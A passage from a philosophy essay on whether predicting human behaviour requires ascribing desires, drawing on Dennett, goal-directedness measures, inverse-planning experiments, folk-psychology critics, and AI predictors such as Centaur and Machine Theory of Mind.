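| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Made 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

A difference of ten bits makes the triangle that went straight to a balloon almost a thousand times more likely to be an agent. The triangle that took a roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because simple reactions to walls were unlikely to bring it to that balloon. The triangle that changed direction is better described as an agent only if its goal can change along the way. With a single fixed goal, the agent description needs 133 bits, more than the device description needs.

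The table has two weaknesses. First, someone could say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four desires tested, so the 66 bits show only that it didn't want a balloon. Second, a blind guess among four moves takes 2 bits per move, or 200 for the random path, so neither description helped predict that path, yet the formula still gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. A goal should predict better than both a blind guess and the best description without goals.

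Orseau and colleagues use the comparison to explain why some cases seem clear. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board position, but describing it as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The same is presumably true of the lectern, since "it stays put" is at least as short as "it wants to stay put".

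For an observer with unlimited computing power, the agent description has only a limited advantage over a device description. The device description could include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. It would then be longer than the agent description only by the length of that program, however long the observer watches. The advantage can keep growing only if the observer also counts computing time, an alternative that Orseau and colleagues suggest. This fits a reading of Dennett's claim as one about effort.

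Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to list candidate goals. They draw reward functions at random, find a good policy for each, and ask how much more likely a given policy is to have come from this process than from picking policies at random. They tested this in small artificial worlds where an agent could always choose to stay where it was. Policies rated as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and to keep more places within reach. A lectern would probably score low on this measure, even if someone credited it with other options, but so would a sentry whose only aim is to remain at his post, and his low score would be a mistake.

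### How people infer goals

Orseau and colleagues took the idea of changing goals from a study of how people infer goals from movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot travelling through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The first experiment used 99 animations.

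Baker and colleagues suspected that viewers run a model of planning backwards. In symbols,

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, maze})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, maze})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{maze})$$

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before the dot moved. The one before it comes from a planner, a rule that turns a goal into behaviour, errors included. Their planner usually takes the shortest route but sometimes strays. They compared four versions:

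- The dot has one goal throughout, and any detour is a mistake.
- The dot can change its goal on the way.
- The dot can visit some other place before going on to its final goal.
- The dot's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards, so a viewer can ignore the rest of the path.

The version with changeable goals matched the ratings best in the first experiment, and Baker and colleagues describe its predictions as very accurate. It fitted best with a 25% chance that the dot would change its goal after each move. Both the viewers and the model were sensitive to whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid and the dot began to go round it, viewers rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, the same opening moves made B look unlikely, because a dot that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

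In two further experiments, viewers judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment or predicted where it would go next. To predict the next move, the model averages what the dot would do under each possible goal, giving more weight to goals that fit the path so far. This is close to Dennett's procedure, except that the model infers the goal from what the dot has done rather than from what it ought to want. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, later models of this kind can closely match observers' inferences about beliefs, preferences, costs and habits.

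These experiments test how people infer goals and provide little evidence about how well goals predict real conduct. Baker and colleagues designed the paths themselves and scored each model by how closely it matched the viewers' judgments, even when the viewers were predicting moves. A model could match astrologers' forecasts perfectly, even though astrology is Dennett's example of a predictive strategy that doesn't work. The results support his claim that people take the intentional stance, at least towards dots in mazes, but they are not evidence for line 1 of the argument, which is about how well belief-desire descriptions fit human behaviour.

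### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that the modeller's choices can decide the result. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse hunting for cheese scores no better than one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every turn serves the goal of reaching the hole equally well. Goals are also vague. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only to stop being hungry.

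Dennett had already answered a version of this objection in 1981. He wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The same reply works for MEG. Somebody has to choose the options, the goal and the baseline, but everyone who uses the same choices gets 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse. A score of zero is also correct when there is no cheese, since "it wants cheese" then doesn't help predict which way the mouse will turn. The mouse may still want cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

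Experiments can remove some of the vagueness about the mouse's goal. An experimenter could feed the mouse beforehand, or swap the cheese for another kind, and see which candidate goal still predicts its turns. If two goals give the same predictions in every situation a predictor will ever meet, the predictor doesn't need to choose between them.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, with two mice in the grid, is harder to answer because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Methods for handling such cases need exponentially more computation as the number of options grows, and people are in this position nearly all the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their own method may be intractable outside small problems. It also requires trying out different policies in the same environment, so nobody could compute MEG from just a record of what someone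 did last year. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that such scores are useful tools if their users are explicit about their assumptions. The argument about prediction needs no more than that, but so far the tools work only on toy problems.

A low score may also mean that an agent is incompetent or misinformed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in a language model that had to find its way across grids presented as text. They compared its moves with the best ones and trained classifiers to infer, from its internal activity, where it placed itself and the goal on the grid. The maps they recovered were coarse, but the model's moves broadly fitted them, so some bad moves may have been sensible given a wrong map.

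They also found that when two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The official goal of reaching the goal square gives no reason to prefer either route, so a predictor would do better by also ascribing to the model a weaker attraction to keys.

### Short tasks and lasting desires

All these scores come from a single short task, in which the goal is usually a place or an object to reach. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller scheme in which a person's lasting general preferences produce new goals in each situation, but the models they tested leave those preferences out. Suppose a woman turns down wine at a dinner. She may want to drive home tonight, or she may have decided years ago that she doesn't want to be someone who drinks. Either desire predicts the refusal, so both would get the same score if that dinner were the only evidence.

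MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this harder to fix than it looks. If someone's choices can affect next week only through how things stand tomorrow, then some goal about tomorrow predicts those choices at least as well as any goal about next week. They construct this goal by giving each possible tomorrow the expected value of next week if that tomorrow comes about. In the same way, one could replace the woman's wish for a sober life with a liking for whichever tomorrows are most likely to lead to one. MEG doesn't depend on the length of a goal's description, so it would never be higher for the lasting desire, even if that desire were a far shorter way to describe what she does.

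## Predicting people without ascribing desires

A method can predict people better than blind guessing without ascribing desires to them. If the woman at the dinner has turned down wine at the last twenty dinners, she will probably turn it down next Friday, and we can predict this without deciding which of the two desires explains her refusal. Several philosophers think that people make most of their everyday predictions like this, from habits, promises, social roles and character traits. If they are right, that would threaten line 1, the claim that no known alternative is nearly as compact as a belief-desire description. It would also threaten line 2, because a predictor with limited resources might settle for the method that takes less effort.

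### Habits, promises and roles

The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, reworks Dennett's examples. She expects Mr Gardner to bring the wine because people usually keep promises that are easy to keep. The Martians could discover this rule by watching people, without knowing what anyone believes or wants, and Andrews thinks that adding a belief and a desire would not make their predictions more accurate. Similarly, a customer with money in her account expects a bank teller to hand over $100 for the same reasons she expects it from a cash machine. It has always happened before, and it is what both are for. In Dennett's terms, the customer is taking the design stance towards the teller.

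Another of Andrews's characters, Curt, wants a delicious ice cream and likes ten of the fifteen flavours on sale. Knowing this leaves ten candidates. But if Curt orders pistachio 80% of the time, his past orders are a much better guide. Specifying one of ten equally likely flavours takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Given his past orders, specifying his choice takes about 1.4 bits on average, assuming he spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other nine flavours he likes.

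José Luis Bermúdez, in *The Domain of Folk Psychology*, remarks that philosophers are unusually unanimous in crediting people's success in dealing with one another to folk psychology. This is the everyday understanding of other people, which most philosophers equate with ascribing beliefs and desires. Bermúdez thinks people often manage without it. Eickers (2023), in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, attributes to him the view that in highly structured, repeatable situations people follow scripts and ascribe no mental states. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson introduced such scripts in 1970s work on artificial intelligence to describe events like a restaurant meal, where everyone knows who does what and in which order. In Eickers's example, a stranger holding a loaf in the street will not hand it over on request, but a baker will, and a customer can know this without any theory of what the baker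 wants.

Defenders of Dennett should grant most of this. On an ordinary evening, the rule about promises is enough. But if the wine shop is shut, all we can predict from the rule is that Mr Gardner may break his promise, since keeping it has become harder. Someone who thinks he wants to give his boss a decent dinner will expect him to try another shop or ring home. Nor does the rule explain why he will get back into the car after buying the bottle, which is what puzzled the Martian. Andrews could easily add further rules, such as "people who stop on the way somewhere usually carry on afterwards". But a great many would be needed, and they would have little in common except that the behaviour they predict gets Mr Gardner home with some wine. In this kind of case, Bennett's unity condition lets us speak of a desire.

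The same goes for Curt. On a normal day, "he likes pistachio best" predicts no more than his record does. Knowing what he likes helps when he is choosing a cake, or when the shop has run out of pistachio but has something similar. So line 1 is plausible for a person's conduct as a whole but false for many parts of it.

Eickers thinks Bermúdez underrates scripts, and points out that people can combine them to cover more than routine situations. For example, a script for buying bread combined with a script for anger covers a customer who complains about the wait and a salesperson who apologises or gets cross. But anger is a mental state, and Eickers's definition of a script explicitly allows for mental states. Scripts therefore look less like an alternative to ascribing mental states as they cover more unusual cases.

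### Character traits

People describe one another mostly in terms of traits. *It's in your nature* (Andrews, 2008) cites a study in which 65% of the terms students used to describe their classmates were trait terms, such as "kind". But if calling Sue generous is only a short way of saying that she wants to help people, then predicting her behavior from her generosity still ascribes a desire to her.

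Andrews argues that ascribing a trait to someone is not just a short way of ascribing a belief and a desire. Children can talk about other people's beliefs and desires at three and a half, but they don't use traits to predict behaviour until they are at school, at least three years after they first understand belief. There is also some evidence that people can learn to use traits without ascribing mental states. Therapists teach some autistic children to call a smiling person "happy" and to expect hugging and laughing from anyone they call happy. Andrews says these children end up with a theory of behaviour rather than of minds, and she suggests that other people's trait words may work similarly.

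The therapy is weak evidence for that suggestion. Happiness is a mood, not a desire, and even if someone can learn a word as a label for behaviour, most people may not use it that way. Much of Andrews's other evidence from children concerns beliefs. A toddler who hears her father say "I'm going to chase you!" expects him to do it, though she is too young to understand much about belief. But Andrews also reports that children talk about desires by the age of two. The toddler may well think that her father wants to chase her, and if so, she predicts his behaviour while ascribing a desire to him but no belief.

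Traits also predict less well than people suppose. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, the more hurried theology students were, the less likely they were to help someone in need. Andrews reports that the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett explain why trait predictions seem to work anyway by pointing out that we mostly see the same people in the same settings. Someone who knows Sue only from the office may predict her well there but be wrong about what she is like on a road trip. People also tend to remember their successful predictions and reinterpret the failures. This should make us more cautious about Dennett's claim that the intentional stance nearly always works, since the people who judge that it works are the ones making the predictions.

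### Decisions that need no forecast

Morton (1996), in *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, doubts that people think about one another's minds mainly to predict. He accepts that they know a great deal about what others will do, but denies that they need to base their decisions on forecasts of particular actions. For instance, Arthur has a carpenter make Zenaida a stand for tying bassoon reeds. Arthur knows it will please her, but not where she will put it or how often she will use it. Wilma has agreed to meet the unreliable Dashiel at a restaurant. She thinks the chance that he will turn up is less than 50%, but she goes anyway because she has no better idea where to find him.

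Part of Morton's case is relevant to line 2 because it concerns the effort of predicting people. Suppose Rosemary and Basil both want the same parking space. To predict Basil, Rosemary has to work out what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Game theory identifies combinations of choices that neither driver would regret, but Morton says its standard form gives no step-by-step way of reasoning towards one. Even in a simpler case, the prediction isn't guaranteed. A woman who wants to leave a building and believes that the front door is the only way out will probably use it, unless she also believes that opening it will set off a bomb, or panics and runs the other way. No finite list of beliefs and desires rules out every such exception.

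Morton thinks people cope by considering fewer possibilities. In what he calls the mutual strategy, each person does roughly the following:

1. Work out, from what everyone involved believes and wants, which outcomes would be standard ones.
2. Keep only those of her own actions that could lead to such an outcome.
3. Drop any that depend on somebody else doing what, given his motives and character, she can't expect of him.
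4. Repeat the third step if there is time, then do one of the things that are left.

She may end up expecting something of the others, but this expectation results from her decision and is not an input to it.

The strategy still begins with everyone's beliefs and desires, and it uses their motives again in the third step. So Morton shows that people might ascribe desires without making forecasts. This weakens one inference in Dennett's favour, because if people ascribe desires largely to coordinate, their habit of doing so is poor evidence that it is the best way to predict.

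Morton also imagines a community whose members classify one another's passing moods as A or B. They cooperate with anyone who seems to be in state A and cheat anyone who seems to be in state B. They also believe that people in state A usually cooperate, which is false, because someone in state A will cheat anyone who seems to be in state B. The practice still benefits two people who each take the other to be in state A. So a concept can survive because it helps people get along, even though the predictions people make with it are wrong. If "desire" were such a concept, line 1 would be false. But predictions like the one about Mr Gardner's car are easy to check, and they usually come true.

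### People who make one another predictable

Morton thinks shared norms make the parking problem manageable by limiting what each driver has to consider. Tadeusz Zawidzki and Victoria McGeer give norms a larger role. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Zawidzki argues that people can read one another's minds as well as they do only because they first make those minds alike, by imitating and teaching one another and by enforcing norms. McGeer, in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), compares this to learning chess. A player can make sense of her opponent's moves because both have learned to play properly. Similarly, people learn to act as someone with their declared beliefs and desires should, and others hold them to that standard.

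On this view, Mr Gardner is easy to predict partly because his parents, teachers and wife have spent years making him so. Dennett could accept that, because beliefs and desires describe Mr Gardner's behaviour just as compactly whatever caused it. McGeer's account also suggests why the description should fit, since people correct one another in terms of beliefs and desires.

Someone who knows the norms often doesn't need to ascribe desires as well. A teller will hand over the $100 whether he loves or hates his job. But norms usually permit more than one action, and people sometimes break them. A host who knows that it is polite to bring something to a dinner can't tell from that alone whether her guest will bring wine or flowers. A manager trying to predict which employee will resign would like to know what each of them wants, because the norms allow any of them to stay or leave.

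### People who reason badly

Dennett's procedure starts by assuming perfect rationality, and Stich argues that this leads to wrong predictions whenever people reason badly. In his best-known example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. By Dennett's account of how people respond to failed predictions, the customer should first suspect that the boy has a false belief about the value of a quarter, or that he wants to cheat. Stich says that anyone would first assume the boy isn't yet good at sums. He also describes an astronaut who can see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so a predictor who treats the astronaut as one can't describe his mistake.

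Desires cause the same trouble. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar at the checkout and eats it. Brown collects spiders, though he doesn't find them pretty, and spends his holiday looking for one in the Nevada desert despite disliking hot weather. Smith ought not to want the chocolate, and it would be odd to say that Brown ought to want the spider, but anyone who knew them would use these desires to predict what they do.

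Dennett could say that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only when people are perfectly rational. He might add that they seldom fall short of this, because natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which are often false. For example, an animal that gets ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will not be poisoned, even though it will be wrong about many foods.

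Dennett could instead allow for agents with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning and use whichever kind best fits the person. Stich finds hints of this in Dennett's work. In a passage Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people correct their idealised predictions with what they learn from experience, but he insists that all this rests on a framework of how people ought to think. Stich would drop the framework too. He thinks we understand others by comparing them with ourselves, which is why we easily recognise a slip in arithmetic but have little idea what to expect from someone who thinks very differently from us.

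Stich's objection seems right, but it applies to perfect rationality and not to ascribing desires. The natural explanation of the boy's mistake assumes that he wanted to give the right change. In terms of reward functions and planners, Stich keeps the reward function unchanged and adds mistakes to the planner, as Baker and colleagues did when they allowed their dots to stray. This makes the description longer, but many weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, so a predictor needs to learn them only once.

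### Predicting others by simulating them

If we understand people by comparing them with ourselves, we may be able to predict them by using our own minds as models. This is the central idea of simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986. In Alvin Goldman's version, as Andrews describes it, the predictor pretends to have the other person's beliefs and desires, adjusts for other differences between them, and then uses her own practical reasoning to reach a decision. She doesn't need a theory of human behaviour, because she can use her own mind instead. Her simulation will also tend to reproduce common human mistakes. If she would have forgotten about the asteroid in the astronaut's place, she may predict that he will.

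A predictor using Goldman's method has to ascribe desires before she can begin, but one using Gordon's may not have to. He thinks the predictor can imagine being in the other person's situation and decide what to do there, without first identifying a desire of her own and then inferring that the other person has it too. Suppose it starts to rain, and Anna expects the man walking ahead of her to step under an awning because she is about to do that herself. Her own wish to stay dry produces the prediction, and she may never think about what he wants.

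Simulation lets a person predict someone without ascribing desires to him only while the two want the same things. Someone who dislikes cheese can predict a mouse only if she adds a desire for cheese to the simulation and keeps it separate from her own tastes, which means ascribing that desire to the mouse. A Martian who never gets wet or hungry would have to do this for nearly every human desire. So simulation makes it easy to get from desires to actions, but predicting people unlike oneself still requires ascribing desires to them.

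Simulation may also be less accurate than it feels. Andrews notes that people struggle to say how they themselves would react to a mugger or a burning building. She cites a finding by Robert Vallone and colleagues that people would predict their own behaviour more accurately if they relied on how often others in their situation did the same thing. If imagination is less accurate than this method even for predicting oneself, it is unlikely to work better for predicting a stranger.

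### Forecasts from phone and government records

Computers can do that sort of counting on a huge scale. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of records for 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed the nearest phone tower whenever someone used a phone. They asked how well any method could predict a user's location in the next hour from her past movements alone. A typical user's history left about 0.8 bits of uncertainty, as if she were choosing between fewer than two places. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

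$$S = -\Pi\log_2\Pi-(1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

Here $S$ is the uncertainty in bits, $N$ is the number of places the user visits, and $\Pi$ is the highest possible share of correct predictions. With $S = 0.8$ and $N \approx 64$, $\Pi$ is 93%.

The 93% is an upper limit that no program in the study reached. Song and colleagues also predicted that each user would be wherever they were most often found at that hour of the week, and this was right about 70% of the time. In many of those hours the user makes no new decision, because they are asleep or at work. Still, nobody could predict a stranger's location as well by asking what the stranger wants. Line 1 is therefore false when the question is where someone will be at four o'clock on a Tuesday.

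The program life2vec uses much richer records. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) used Danish national registers, which cover about six million people, to represent each life as a text-like sequence, with events such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address as the words. They trained a neural network on these sequences, partly by having it fill in missing events, and then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the four years from 2016. It was right about 78% of the time in a sample in which half the people died.

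This is impressive, but most people who die do not choose to, so it is little evidence that the network can predict what people do. In a more relevant test, Savcisens and colleagues used the network to predict how people would answer questions about how extraverted they were, and it did better than their simpler methods. The registers do not directly record what anyone wants, but they do record what people studied, where they moved and which jobs they took, which people choose partly because of what they want.

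### Centaur

Centaur is a program that predicts people's choices. To build it, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session, including the instructions, in plain English. They then trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on these transcripts to predict each participant's next choice, without giving it a reward function.

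To test Centaur, the researchers kept some participants' data out of its training. They scored each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the participant's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments 0.56. These averages mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the psychologists' models gave it 57%. Centaur predicted better without the explicit desires that many of the psychologists' models contain, in the form of numbers for how much the participant values each outcome.

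Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three tasks that differed from those in its training data. The first was a familiar task with a new story, in which participants travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The second was a gambling task with three options instead of the two in the training data. The third tested logical reasoning, which was missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama in all three.

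Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicts human choices well but makes systematically different choices from people when it performs a task by itself. These are good objections to calling Centaur a simulated person, but they matter less here because a predictor doesn't have to behave like the people it predicts.

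A more relevant doubt is whether Centaur really predicts people without information about their desires. Its transcripts often state what earns points or money, and Llama had already learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain one another by what they want. Centaur's success therefore can't show that such information is unnecessary. Whether anything inside the program amounts to ascribing a desire is a separate question.

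### When circumstances change

The usual reply to all these alternatives is that they work in familiar circumstances but fail when people's incentives or information change. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data depend on what people were trying to achieve under the policies of the time, so a forecaster who relies on those patterns may go wrong when the policy changes.

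One of Morton's cases shows how ascribing desires can help with prediction. Yolanthe and Bruno have arranged to meet at the train station, but a strike has stopped the trains and she has come by bus. She can no longer rely on the arrangement to predict where he will be. She remembers that he likes high places with a view and that he knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura above the gorge. Her guess depends on likings that have nothing to do with trains, so the strike doesn't undermine it. Still, Morton says she will not be at all surprised if Bruno isn't there.

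One test of Centaur also supports the reply. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some of its tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would presumably have obeyed. On some of the tasks, Centaur kept making predictions that fit participants who had read the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on what the participants were trying to do. Its success with magic carpets and three-way gambles is evidence against this, though the participants in those tasks still had much the same goal as before, which was to win.

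The evidence that ordinary belief-desire predictions cope well with change is also poor. Andrews argues that our predictions are worst in complex and unfamiliar situations. She allows that we probably think about beliefs and desires when trying to outwit an enemy, but expects us to be right about the enemy less often than about a waiter. People predicted poorly what would happen in Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram described the set-up to a group of Yale students beforehand, and none of them expected more than three people in a hundred to continue to the highest voltage, but 26 of the 40 participants did.

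A defender of Dennett could say that the students ascribed the wrong desires, underestimating how much people want to avoid defying someone in charge. That may be true, but it is easy to say afterwards, just as it was easy to find a desire that fitted the lectern. Once Milgram had his results, anyone could predict the next group of participants fairly well by assuming that about two-thirds would obey. Without that figure, the students had to rely on what they thought people were like.

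## What counts as a predictor having ascribed a desire

Line 3 of the argument holds only if using a belief-desire description amounts to ascribing beliefs and desires. Suppose three predictors all correctly expect Mr Gardner to stop for a bottle of wine on his way home. They may still differ in whether they treat him as wanting the wine.

### Three grades of ascription

The Martian makes his prediction by simulating every molecule in Mr Gardner's head. No single part of the simulation stands for wanting wine, but someone who understood brains well enough could work out from it that Mr Gardner wants some. Mr Gardner's desire is then *derivable* from the predictor's model.

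Imagine that the satnav in his car has learned to forecast where he will stop. Its forecasts depend on an internal number that is high when he wants to buy something on the way and low when he doesn't. If an engineer lowered this number and changed nothing else, the satnav would forecast that he will drive straight home. The satnav *represents* his desire, meaning that a distinct internal variable stands for the desire and the prediction depends on it. A number that rose and fell with his desire but didn't affect the forecast would not count as representing it.

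A neighbour who overheard the phone call also expects him to stop, but she can use what she knows in other ways. If the wine shop closes early, she could ring to warn him or lend him a bottle. If she dislikes him, she could buy the last bottle before he gets there. His desire is *available* to her other reasoning and planning, but not to the satnav if the number affects only the forecast of his next stop.

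If derivability were enough for ascription, line 3 would be true for an uninteresting reason. The Martian would count as ascribing desires to Mr Gardner, although Nozick invented the Martians as beings who don't see us that way. A complete list of the positions of the molecules in his brain would count too, although it doesn't predict anything. Lines 1 and 2 would be unnecessary, because an accurate physical model would qualify without using a compact description. Line 5 would also follow automatically, since a whole-brain simulation contains a person's lasting values as well as her wish for a drink.

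The representation standard fits the argument better. It is roughly Dennett's 1971 standard, which requires the predictor's calculation to include a goal but doesn't require anyone to call it a desire. On this standard, line 3 follows from line 2 if using a belief-desire description means computing with variables for beliefs and desires, but not if it only means making the same forecasts as someone who computes with them.

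Dennett's own account of belief also gives a reason to require availability. To ascribe a desire to Mr Gardner is, in the ordinary sense, to believe that he has it. Dennett would decide whether a predictor believes this by asking whether we can predict the predictor better if we suppose that it does. The supposition hardly helps with the satnav, because "It forecasts a stop when this number is high" covers everything it does, much as one sentence covered everything about Bennett's animal with the tentacles. It helps more with the neighbour, whose warning, loan and spiteful purchase have little in common except that they all make sense given what she thinks Mr Gardner wants. By this standard, line 3 could be false of some very accurate predictors.

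### Trees and human values

A limited predictor might be more likely than the Martian to represent desires. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asks whether an AI trained only to predict the world would learn human values in the process. He asks because, if it did, developers might be able to find those values inside the AI and make them its goal.

Wentworth considers a simulation of every molecule in some group of people. It contains all the information about their values, just as the people themselves do, and it can predict anything they do. But picking out those values also requires what he calls the embedding, which specifies how they correspond to features of the simulation. He concludes that predictive power alone doesn't define human values.

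Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule model of a forest contains all its trees but doesn't indicate which molecules belong to a tree. Yet researchers have found that many neural networks trained for prediction have a very simple embedding of "tree", which may be the activity of one neuron or a pattern of activity across a few. Wentworth notes that this happens with a variety of network designs and training data, so it can't depend on anything very special about one network.

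His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in the trunk may have some effect on the other side of the forest, but the random motion of the air in between hides that effect from any observer who isn't also tracking the air. A predictor that can't pass around all the details benefits from passing around the summary instead, but the Martian doesn't need a summary. So Wentworth's argument, like line 2, applies to predictors with limited resources.

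Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction much as "tree" is, and that the information in it divides roughly into parts. Values would be one of these parts, somewhat as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. Human values may seem too much of a jumble to be a natural abstraction, since they look like rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but Wentworth replies that trees are a jumble too. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values.

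He later explained that the 70% covered both the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions and the general hypothesis about such abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about the values themselves, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures.

That qualification is important for line 3. A predictor could have simple variables for wine, promises and dinner parties but none for how much Mr Gardner cares about any of them. It would need variables for the things themselves to describe his surroundings, even if it predicted his movements entirely from habits. Only a variable for how much he cares would represent a desire. Even if such a variable exists, it may be hard to find. Wentworth says that we don't know what sort of thing we would be looking for, so researchers might not recognise it even if they saw it.

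### Describing people in other terms

Charlie Steiner once thought that the right kind of model of people would automatically learn their values if it were trained for accuracy. He came to doubt this because a model flexible enough to learn human values would also be flexible enough to predict people in some other way. He calls the terms in which an AI predicts the world best its "native ontology", and these terms need not include beliefs and desires.

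Limiting the AI's resources might not solve the problem. Steiner accepts that people may use the intentional stance because it is efficient, but he doesn't think it is the only efficient way to predict people. His evidence is that the psychological models people use have changed over history. He therefore thinks an AI would need an artificial intentional stance, which is a way of describing people that it learns partly from how they describe one another. This may differ from the AI's own best way of predicting them.

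If Steiner's target is line 3, the historical evidence is not strong enough. People have blamed bad temper on too much yellow bile, on demons and on unhappy childhoods, but presumably they always expected a hungry man to look for food. Ideas about where desires come from seem to have varied much more than the practice of using desires to predict people. History does suggest that two efficient predictors might ascribe quite different desires to the same person. But a predictor that ascribed desires of some kind would still satisfy line 3, even if those desires seemed strange to us.

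In *The AI is the model*, Steiner gives a different reason to doubt that an AI would contain a separate object corresponding to human values. To represent his desire to go to the gym, an AI needs a suitable notion of him, and notions of "go" and "gym" that fit the world as he sees it. He compares that world to a tick's, which consists largely of things to climb and warm-blooded animals to bite. A full statement of human values would have to score every possible history of the world, which is far too much to construct or use. A workable version would keep referring back to the AI's model of how people see things, so almost every part of the AI would be relevant to it.

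This is a better argument against a single variable for everything someone values than against variables for particular desires. The satnav already has a representation of shops, which it needs to give directions. It could use this to represent that Mr Gardner wants to stop at one, without representing what he thinks of friendship or how he would like the world to be in a hundred years. So line 3 could be true of particular desires even if Steiner is right about values as a whole.

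### A network that learned what others prefer

One early experiment tested whether a neural network trained only to predict behaviour would come to represent preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how simulated agents would move around small grids containing walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own fixed reward function, which usually gave it one favourite object, and it planned the best route given those rewards and a small penalty for each move. The network had no access to the reward functions and had to predict what each agent would do in a new grid from what that agent had done in earlier ones.

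One part of the network turned an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, and another part used this list and the new grid to make predictions. In one version, the list had only two numbers and the network received just a few single moves from the agent's past. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the two numbers for 100 agents, they could easily read the agents' favourite objects from the plot, even when they had trained the network only to predict the next move.

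The result was less clear when the agents were themselves neural networks that could see only part of the grid or none of it. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer on 120 such agents and tested it on another 120. Two numbers per agent were no longer enough for good predictions, and with eight, the researchers struggled to find any structure in the numbers. They then added a penalty for carrying more information than necessary. With the penalty, two of the eight numbers tracked which of three types an agent belonged to, two tracked its favourite object, and the other four carried no information.

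So the preference became a recognisable variable only when a very short list or the penalty pushed the network to compress. This supports the idea behind line 2 that limited resources push a predictor towards such variables. It also shows that a network can learn to predict agents with preferences without representing those preferences in a form that an observer can easily recognise. When agents couldn't see the objects, their preferences didn't affect their behaviour, and the network kept no estimate of those preferences.

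Everything the network learned from an agent's past had to pass through the list, so the list as a whole affected the predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues also used the list to interpret a difference they hadn't known about. Agents that could see but had no memory fell into two groups, and when the researchers compared the predictions for a typical member of each, they found that one group explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on a variable in the list, but that variable stood for a habit of following walls rather than a desire.

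The network also learned to allow for what an agent couldn't see. Sometimes the objects changed places while an agent was fetching something else. The network had the whole grid as input, but if the change was out of the agent's sight, the network predicted that the agent would head back to where its favourite object had been. It did this even when its training had included no such changes.

These experiments show that a network can learn something close to a belief-desire description from behaviour alone. But the task was easy because the agents' designers had given them reward functions, and in the simplest experiments the agents also planned perfectly. People make mistakes, and Stuart Armstrong has argued that the same behaviour can fit different desires.

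### Reading beliefs inside language models

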